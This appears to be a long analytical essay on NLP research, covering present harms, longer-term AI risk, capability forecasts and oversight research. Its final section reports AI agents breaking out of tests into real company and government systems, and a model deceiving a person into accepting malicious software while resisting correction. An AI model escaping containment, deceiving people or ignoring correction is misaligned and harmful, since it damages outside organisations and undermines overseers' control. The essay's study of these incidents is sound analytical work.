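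Tests of an AI's behavior have to resemble the conditions in which it will be used. In a comment on the July letter, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters". A model might refuse to copy itself in a laboratory but copy itself during a long task on a company's servers.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its output. If they could tell that a model had recognised a test, they would know to put less trust in its good behaviour.

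Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems that work faster than people can read. For example, one model might check another's 50,000 lines of code and send an engineer the 20 lines that look most suspicious. The engineer has to trust the checker, which may have missed a fault that the first model also missed. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has yet made this kind of oversight reliable, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Zachary Kenton, who leads an oversight team at Google, is more hopeful. His comment on the letter calls oversight "a tractable problem", but one that needs more research and time.

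It is hard to say how much safety research has helped so far, though some of it has changed how companies build models. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), whose work Bowman counted as part of research on AI risk, trained a model on people's preferences between summaries. Developers later used the same approach to make chatbots follow instructions. This made the models easier to control in everyday use but also much easier to sell, so research meant to make AI safer can also speed up its spread.

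Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. His statement could mean that safety research has achieved little, or that it has achieved a good deal while the systems improved even faster.

A controlled test could measure part of the benefit. One team would train several models with hidden faults, such as a tendency to sabotage code on certain subjects, and mix them with sound ones. Other teams would look for the faults, some with interpretability tools and some with ordinary tests alone. If the teams with the tools found more faults without raising more false alarms, that would be good evidence that the tools work on today's models. But a far more capable model might hide its faults better than the test models did.

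## The case for treating both as one problem, and whether they compete

Some researchers think present harms and longer-term risks both deserve attention. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that the two are connected. In their view, people worried about the distant future should care about today's problems, because the policies, research directions and partnerships that form now could affect that future. For example, a law on who is responsible for a chatbot's output may still be in force when chatbots are far more capable. People working on immediate problems could in turn use forecasts from those who study longer-term risks.

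In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) had already suggested that both sides could work together on persuading more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, supporting technical research that makes both current and future systems safer, and backing policies that cover both.

This view combines the modest claim that both kinds of work need many of the same methods and rules with the bolder claim that present harms could build up into a catastrophe.

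### Shared methods

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes most research relevant to human survival as also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and calls this overlap "a feature, not a bug". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what researchers publish in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searching two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, following citations from 11 influential papers, and keeping 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual inputs that cause a system to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward, and included some papers on existential risk.

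Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They think defining it by the risk of extinction puts off researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and could turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

The breadth of the review's results is partly due to its search terms, which included "robust", a standard word for a classifier that copes with noisy data. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and largely missed preprints and online forums, where much discussion of existential risk takes place. The review is good evidence that a large literature on AI safety has little to do with extinction, but weaker evidence about how people who call themselves AI safety researchers spend their time.

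### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defends the bolder claim most fully. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions until they can't recover from a further shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission makes little difference but the total may do irreversible damage.

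She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fake evidence has made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break into networked household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

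The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how such harms might combine but not how likely that is. The position paper *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly suggests ways existing systems could worsen dangers from other sources without directly causing the disaster.

An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the same connections spread vaccines and aid, and the world's economies recovered. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent. She also allows for a weaker version of her theory that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

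Critics may also say that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. Her theory still needs a clearer test. She expects temporary recoveries, so a good year would not count against the theory, while almost any bad news could count in its favour. To test it, a researcher would have to say in advance which measurements, over how many years, would show that institutions were not getting weaker.

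### From a wrong answer to a failed emergency response

To see how strong the connection is, consider one possible path from an unreliable chatbot to a large-scale disaster:

1. Chatbots give many people false information.
2. People believe it, or become unsure what to believe.
3. They lose trust in shared sources, such as a health agency or a national broadcaster.
4. In an epidemic, too few of them follow official advice.
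5. An outbreak that the authorities could have contained kills a great many people.

The European Broadcasting Union's study of news answers showed that the first step has already happened. The persuasion experiments give the second step some support, since people could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. However, most of the effect faded, and the experiments did not measure trust in institutions. The remaining steps depend on politics, journalism and public health as well as on AI.

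A chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the last four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of wrong answers leading to disaster would be about 6%. At 10% each, it would be one in 10,000. Nobody knows the real figures. Accurate chatbots might also leave the public better informed.

An NLP researcher doesn't need to know them to decide that chatbots should make fewer mistakes. More accurate answers help people today, and they would also help prevent the disaster if the chain is real. For risks of this kind, researchers mostly don't have to choose between reducing present harms and preventing future ones.

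Kasirzadeh's theory connects present harms to some longer-term risks, but it leaves sudden loss of control as a largely separate problem. Bowman's theorem-proving system, for example, could seize computers and still be perfectly accurate about the news. Kasirzadeh herself recommends different institutions for her two kinds of risk. She wants a network of bodies to watch for accumulating harm in each sector, and central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons.

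### Proposals for joint work

Roytburg and Miller, who measured how rarely ethics and safety researchers write papers together, think the obstacles are more social and institutional than intellectual. They made three proposals in 2025.

They want shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaking and treats different groups fairly. Such tests could expose problems that separate tests miss. Suppose a company makes its chatbot harder to trick by having it refuse anything that looks suspicious. The chatbot may then refuse more harmless requests in African American English, much as the moderation filters removed harmless posts, but a safety test alone would show only that the chatbot had become harder to trick.

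They also propose conference tracks, workshops and training for doctoral students that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Each community could also borrow the other's methods. Interpretability tools from safety research could help auditors find out why a system discriminates. Ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help decide whose values a model should follow.

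The two sides can support the same policies without agreeing about extinction. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, recommends what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One person may support a law on outside audits of language models because she worries about discrimination, and another because he worries about loss of control, even if they still disagree about which danger is greater.

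### Conflicts that unity can hide

Calling the two concerns one problem may hide the disagreements. Prunkl and Whittlestone think people overuse the split between near-term and long-term, but they still find deep differences behind it. People disagree about moral questions, such as whether people alive today, or the worst off, should come first, and about factual ones, such as how fast AI will improve. They quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said he doesn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he doesn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, which is that nobody can work on either problem productively yet.

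A joint programme would also have to decide who counts as an expert. Roytburg and Miller note a complaint that ethicists' calls for "justice" are too vague for engineers to act on, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Bender among researchers who question what the AI safety community adds. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people in the global North for treating extinction as the most important risk. It adds that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't properly describe the dangers to the global South either. A panel of American ethicists and safety researchers could therefore resolve their disagreements and still leave out relevant experts, such as someone who has studied misinformation in Kenya.

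The better-funded side might also set the priorities for both. A researcher who studies dialect bias might get a grant only if she presents discrimination as a step towards catastrophe. If funders later lost interest in catastrophe, they might drop her work too, even though the people it helps would need it just as much.

Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to make their disagreements explicit by stating their assumptions and finding out what the other side believes. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's fears about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. They disagreed more about whether work on the problem was important and useful now, which a survey of arrival dates couldn't settle.

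This answer is convincing for shared tests and audits, where people can cooperate without agreeing on their reasons. It is less helpful with money, because a funder who can afford only one more project must still choose between present harms and longer-term risks. A joint programme could at least publish how much it will spend on each, so that any cut to either side's share would be visible.

### The distraction argument

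Critics of the focus on extinction often call it a distraction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why we shouldn't care about both. The critics' best answer is that some things are in limited supply, which gives this argument:

1. Talk of longer-term risks attracts a resource, such as money, towards those risks.
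2. The total supply of that resource does not grow enough to cover the increase.
3. At least some of the difference would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Therefore, present harms receive less of that resource than they would have done.

The resource could be public concern, research effort, money or political attention, and the argument may hold for one and not another. It also depends on what would have happened otherwise, so growth in both areas doesn't refute it. Suppose a parliament held ten hearings on biased AI last year and twelve this year. If it would have held sixteen this year without the debate about extinction, that debate displaced four hearings.

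In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, more company statements about the future, and more laws aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They find little evidence that such talk caused these effects. For example, they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction.

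They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Uuk is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. They are right that the causal claims lack evidence, but that does not rule out distraction.

### Public concern

The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

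Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

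The table gives the average change in ratings that came from reading about existential risks.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

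Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing it. If anything, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect was weaker in the third study. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which the distraction argument would predict. Testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not recur in the third study, but that study had no British participants and had people rate every statement in a category, whereas the second had shown them only one. The fall could have been due to chance, or it could have depended on either of those differences.

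The third study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a small fall remains possible. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the result. The statement in its text that Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction is more accurate.

Their experiments also made it easy to care about both, because participants could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a voter or a funder often has to choose. Reading five headlines in one afternoon may also affect people differently from months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably counts the results as evidence against a simple version of distraction among individuals, but says they leave open the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas. It contrasts them with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential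 governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Research effort and money

Publication counts are consistent with safety research displacing ethics research, but don't establish it. Safety overtook ethics in the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified. The people it attracted may otherwise have studied bias, or they may have worked on faster chips or better translation, in which case ethics lost no researchers to safety. Some papers also serve both purposes, so counting each under a single heading can overstate the competition between the two.

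The argument that work on one problem displaces work on the other is probably stronger for a single university department than for the whole field. A department that can hire only one lecturer in responsible AI must choose between an expert in discrimination and an expert in loss of control. The same goes for a public research agency with a fixed budget.

Private donations are harder to judge. Someone who gives money to AI safety because he fears extinction might otherwise have given it to research on pandemics, not hate-speech filters, in which case his donation takes money from other work on catastrophes. A company that funds both AI safety and research on present harms from one budget is more likely to take the money for safety from the research on present harms.

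Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. The analysis can't show whether those organisations would have received more without that concern. Swoboda and colleagues also cite the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023, almost eight times the 2022 figure, but that is commercial investment and is weak evidence about grants for either kind of research.

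### Laws and summits

Displacement is especially plausible in politics, because a summit has a limited number of sessions and legislators can study only so many bills. Critics can point to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Swoboda and colleagues agree that it emphasised existential risk, but they compare it to a climate summit, which naturally gives global warming priority over local air pollution. The comparison is not very good, because chatbots and moderation filters, unlike local pollution, cross borders, and governments could have given them more of the agenda.

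Recent policy suggests that concern about catastrophic risks has not displaced attention to present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said that it could hold back innovation and that it ignored dangers from smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. A House of Lords report warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers, although it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

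These examples show that politicians who heard warnings about extinction still acted on present harms. They don't show how much more they would have done without those warnings. California's legislature, for example, spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows how it would have used that time otherwise.

International documents suggest a division of labour. According to Roytburg and Miller, major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't deal with long-term catastrophe. This division is harmless if governments act on both kinds of document. If they turned the safety reports into laws and left the ethics recommendations unused, that would support the critics.

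### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out whether the concerns compete for public support, researchers could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment but ask participants to divide £100 between charities that work on biased hiring software, on loss of control of AI, and on a cause unrelated to AI. If reading headlines about extinction led participants to shift money mainly from the unrelated cause, the headlines would be drawing little support away from work on present harms. The study should include British participants and repeat the question after several weeks.

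Researchers could test whether work on longer-term risks draws effort away from present harms by comparing scientists who narrowly won a grant for AI safety with scientists who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar apart from the money. If the winners later published fewer papers on present harms than the others, the grants probably displaced some of that work. Funders could help by releasing the scores of rejected applications and saying which other projects the same money could have paid for.

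Researchers could measure political attention using the records of parliamentary hearings and summits. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines, sorted documents by whether they deal with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. Researchers could sort the hours of each hearing in the same way, for several years before and after the 2023 pause letter, and compare countries where the letter got much coverage with those where it got little. If hearings on bias and job loss became rarer mainly where extinction took up more time, while other technology topics kept their usual share, that would be good evidence for the critics' claim of distraction.

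## Whether the field misjudged how fast its systems would improve

How soon NLP researchers needed to prepare for more capable systems depended on how fast those systems would improve. Suppose a doctoral student chose a five-year project in 2020. If language models were close to the limits of their methods, she could reasonably study the harms of existing systems and leave future systems to later students. If the models were about to improve quickly, she would finish in 2025 as an expert on systems that companies had already replaced, and few people would have studied the new ones.

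Anyone who thought the technology had stalled had a good reason to wait before working on longer-term risks. Slow progress would not have removed every such risk, though, since even a mediocre system can do great damage if enough people use it. It is also possible for systems to improve quickly without causing a catastrophe, so fast progress does not prove that one is coming.

### Form and meaning

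In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument for a limit on what language models can learn. They objected to people hyping these models as "understanding" language, and argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the words themselves, and meaning, in their sense, is the link between the words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

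They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two people on land send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, without ever seeing the land. Eventually it can reply in place of one of the people, and the other doesn't notice. The octopus stands for a language model that has learned from text alone.

In the story, harder questions expose the octopus. For example, it might soon give itself away if someone asked how to mend a boat with the driftwood on a particular beach, because it has never seen a boat or a beach.

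The argument therefore makes one claim about meaning and another about performance. The claim about meaning follows from the definition, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that encounters only language can't learn it. Bowman found this convincing under some definitions of meaning, but stressed that it predicts little. A translation system that built a detailed internal model of the world from text, and consulted it for every sentence, would still work without meaning in this sense, however good its translations were.

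Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the octopus story as a prediction about performance, namely that the octopus will eventually fail in a way people can see. That prediction has held up poorly, because chatbots now give useful answers to many practical questions. But chatbots are an imperfect test of it, since developers train many of them on images and people's ratings of their replies as well as on text.

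Bowman complained that other researchers had turned Bender and Koller's claim about meaning into a claim about performance. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), for instance, cited it as a reason to try a new training technique, but their model still learned from text alone, so no such technique could help if Bender and Koller were right. Bowman blamed the papers that cited the argument, but Bender and Koller's octopus story probably encouraged the confusion, because it ends with a visible failure.

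Other critics thought the dispute was largely about words. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that text is obviously enough for "understanding" in the sense of knowing how language is structured, but obviously not in the sense of being able to act in the world. It also objects that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already know something about communication.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence that text contains more about the world than the story suggests. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and image systems represent pictures the same way. A simple mathematical transformation can bring the two sets of numbers into close alignment, even when one system learned only from text and the other only from images. Bender and Koller could reply that this shared structure doesn't establish what the words refer to, just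 as a street plan without names can be accurate and still not tell you which city it shows. But the structure is useful even so, which may help explain why systems trained on text perform so well.

NLP researchers were evenly divided in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In the Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues found that 51% thought some such model could, in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The figure was 67% for models that also learned from images or other data. Agreement on text-only models was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Because Americans were overrepresented, a more balanced sample might well have put overall agreement below half. The survey also left "understand" undefined, so some respondents may have disagreed only about what the word means.

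For anyone deciding whether to prepare for better systems, how well the systems perform matters more than whether they understand language. A résumé screener can reject an applicant whether or not it understands the résumé. Even if Bender and Koller were right about meaning, their argument was no reason to expect progress to stop.

### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman's evidence of underclaiming comes mostly from how researchers wrote about failures. One case began with a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who used a simple program to add text to passages. The additions fooled systems that answer questions about the passages, but didn't fool people. The table gives the scores Bowman collected for one of the systems they tested and two later ones, where 100 would mean every answer matched the correct one.

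| System | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, first set | Altered passages, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on the first set and from 50 to 23 on the second. BERT and XLNet were pretrained on a large amount of general text before they were trained on the task, a method that came after ReasoNet. Yet in 2020, an award-winning paper by Linzen cited the 2017 result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited work.

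The newer systems were still easy to fool. XLNet scored 20 points lower on the first altered set than on the original passages, and 12 points lower on the second. Linzen's broader point, that systems behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data, may therefore have been right in 2020, but the cited evidence showed a problem about twice as bad as it was by then.

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track at NAACL 2021. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, compared with two years in a similar check of EMNLP later that year.

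Ten papers is a small sample. If a quarter of all such papers had covered newer models, a random ten would still have about a 6% chance of including none. The result is good evidence that papers covering newer models were uncommon, but not that none existed.

The delay mattered because the models had changed so much. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time and that researchers may choose an old model to check an earlier result. But DeBERTa worked so much like BERT that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on both. Without such comparisons, someone reading up on a subject would see the latest models' successes alongside an earlier generation's weaknesses, and might conclude that the successes were not real.

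Some tests also make a model look worse than it is. Researchers build these tests by asking people to write questions for a particular model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. If a model answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, a test made from the other five gives it a score of zero. The test can show where the model goes wrong, but the score does not measure how often it does. Bowman criticised the stochastic parrots paper for citing results on data selected in a related way as evidence that language models do not understand language at all.

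He chose these cases to illustrate a problem, so they show that it occurred in prominent papers but not how common it was in the literature.

### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make three things clear:

1. What kind of model failed.
2. Whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models.
3. Whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

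Under this rule, Linzen might have written that a 2017 system, much weaker than the models of 2020, scored 39 on passages altered to mislead systems of its kind. This would have added one line and left little room for misunderstanding.

Bowman deliberately applied the rule only to failures. Developers have good reason to check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but a failure often disappears in the next model without anyone reporting it.

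The best current model is not always the right comparison for research on documented harms. A hospital may still be using a 2022 transcription system in 2026, and that system's mistakes matter to patients even if a newer one doesn't make them. Researchers should also say which systems people are using. Otherwise, a company could dismiss a real problem by pointing to a better product that its customers don't have.

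### The danger of hype

Bowman was just as clear that exaggeration does harm, because it can lead organisations to use unreliable systems where mistakes are serious, and it damages the field's credibility. His example was a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, a claim later studies found to be severely overstated. A hospital that took it literally might have stopped paying for interpreters, but three years later Taira and colleagues still found Google Translate unreliable in Armenian.

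In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) worries more about how hype could harm the field itself. He advises researchers on how to talk to journalists and warns of another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse after systems fall short of what was promised. Britain's Lighthill report concluded in 1973 that discoveries in AI had nowhere produced the major impact researchers had promised, and American funding also fell that decade. The effect took five to ten years to appear because projects already under way kept their money.

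Wilson argues that realistic expectations would do the field little damage compared with a sudden collapse of public interest. This is plausible, though he doesn't try to measure either effect, and he acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the conditions for another AI winter exist now. His argument mainly concerns researchers' own prospects. A collapse in funding could reduce some harms by slowing the spread of bad products, but it would probably also end much of the research that exposes those harms.

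In the Metasurvey, 30% of researchers expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty. Only 7% agreed outright with the ten-year forecast, and the rest of the 30% agreed weakly. That forecast runs until 2032, so it may still come true.

### Whether the two warnings conflict

Wilson asks researchers to be realistic about their systems, but he doesn't ask them to play the systems down. One cause he lists for the AI winter of the 1980s is a form of underclaiming, in which researchers "disowned" expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, although businesses were using them successfully. He suggests reminding the public that NLP also helped to build search engines and spam filters.

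Wilson is wary of sweeping negative claims. A 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues argued that some language models can't think, because their accuracy collapses on very complex tasks. Wilson points out that human brains have limits too, and nobody concludes that people can't think. He and Bowman would both prefer that researchers state which tasks a model fails and how often.

When researchers are unsure how good a system is, warnings against overestimating it and warnings against underestimating it lead to different plans. Suppose tests put its success rate on some task between 60% and 90%. A hospital that wants to rely on the system should plan for 60%, because overestimating it could hurt patients, while a bank that fears criminals will use the system against it should plan for 90%, because underestimating it could leave the bank exposed. Publishing the whole range helps both, but saying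 only that the system "works" or "doesn't really understand" will mislead one of them.

Headlines have little room for ranges, so there is pressure to choose a side. Someone who has seen companies oversell their products may think it safer to err on the low side. Bowman replied that users who see a system working will stop listening to its critics. This is sensible, but he offered no evidence of how often it happens.

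### The record since 2022

Only 17% of respondents to the Metasurvey agreed that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, far fewer than respondents had guessed would agree. Language models then improved enormously. This doesn't show that the other 83% were wrong, because they could have expected such improvement and still rejected so strong a statement.

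The systems have clearly improved. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon" using tasks, mostly in software, that it has also given to skilled people. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people an hour.

| Model | Released | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
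| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first estimate comes from an earlier set of tasks, and the one for GPT-5 predates a correction that lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. Neither caveat much affects the overall increase, which was more than a thousandfold in four years. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that growth sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, as developers run out of room to shift more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

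The highest estimates are less certain than the lower ones, because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR also lacks the capacity to test every new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the latest systems may be missing.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success, which it later lowered, but only about one hour at 80%. People can quote the longer horizon to impress investors or the shorter one to reassure the public.

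A second trend shows how quickly even specialists' forecasts can go out of date. *Think Fast* examines tasks that models complete without writing out any reasoning. This ability matters for oversight because nobody can check reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The study's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon for such tasks could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

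By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the time horizon of OpenAI's newest model at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, but even the bottom of the range is above the forecast for 2028. The forecasters had recent data and a professional interest in getting the answer right, so it would be unfair to treat underestimating progress as a failing peculiar to NLP researchers.

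Neither trend tests the Metasurvey's statement. It allowed for all the computing power and data that could exist this century, so it has more than seventy years left to come true. It was also limited to "established existing techniques." Some of the progress since 2022 came from new ways of using reinforcement learning, and it is debatable whether those count as established.

The word "any" also matters. A model that can write software for hours may be no help to someone receiving abusive messages in a language with little training data. The moderation systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested still performed close to chance in Arabic, and commercial transcribers still made many more mistakes for people with aphasia. On the evidence so far, the 83% may turn out to be right.

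Other answers in the survey will be easier to check. Half the respondents thought systems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, to solve some important problems. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. The second result surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't meet that description.

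The survey had no question about how fast systems would improve over the next few years, so it can't show what share of the field misjudged the pace. Other evidence suggests many people did. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts forecast date for machines that outperform people moved much earlier, and Bowman cites NLP papers that present old weaknesses as current. Someone could be right that scale wouldn't solve everything and still be wrong to expect little change by 2026.

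### Agents that entered outside systems

In 2021, a language model breaking into a company during a test was still hypothetical. By late 2026, it had happened several times. Most of the incidents in the table come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and the attack on Hugging Face is the one described earlier.

| Developer | When it happened | When it became public | Outcome |
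|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | A model entered the systems of three companies |
| OpenAI | 18 June | 24 September | An agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics |
| OpenAI | July | July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | Not stated | 30 July | Models entered the systems of three organisations |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | A model entered another company's systems |

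Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, adds a case that OpenAI disclosed on 5 August, in which an agent broke into a real website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found signs of failed attempts to break into a Canadian government website and the site of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It thought the agents that targeted the US site appeared to come from OpenAI, but could not confidently say the same of those that targeted the Canadian site.

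The known damage was limited. The Australian government said the portal held only aggregate data and that no personal information had been accessed. In a different kind of incident, one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam and went no further.

Critics of the industry blame poor security at the companies, and a good deal of evidence supports them. OpenAI had reduced its model's safeguards because it believed the test was isolated, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. A single contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got out, and said that Meta's case involved a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The incidents at these companies are therefore not independent, and one contractor's mistakes could account for several of them.

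Poor security explains how the agents could reach the internet, but not what they did there or how they got into other organisations' systems. An older model in the same badly configured test would probably have done no damage, because it couldn't have broken into anything. Security that was good enough for the systems of 2021 had become inadequate, and Bowman feared the field would miss this sort of change if it understated what its models could do.

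He had also warned that systems that deal with people only through text could still be dangerous. That warning has held up better than the prediction that the octopus would fail. It made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents had learned the meaning of "server" in Bender and Koller's sense.

The incidents are harder to interpret as evidence about loss of control. Many of the models had instructions to break into something. Anthropic's models, for example, were supposed to find secret information in a fictional scenario, and may have treated real systems as part of the exercise. That would be a serious mistake, but different from knowingly defying an instruction.

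A case Anthropic described in October fits this explanation less well. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, its model Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person into accepting malicious software. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

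The frequency of such behaviour is also uncertain. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. But many of those runs may have given the model no way out, so the rate among runs where it could escape may be higher. Safeguards, tasks and models also differ, so the figure can't predict what will happen in ordinary use.

The incidents were an early warning, but people learned of them late. Google's break-ins became public about four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the incident there. Some warnings did change decisions. In September, OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

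To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to keep operating after people discovered it, defeat their attempts to shut it down, and do vast damage. The disclosed incidents all fell far short of that. The announcements from July to October also do not prove that agents were escaping more often. The incidents in Australia and at Google happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became known only afterwards, when companies and journalists had started to look.

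## Explanations for the slow response, tested against the evidence

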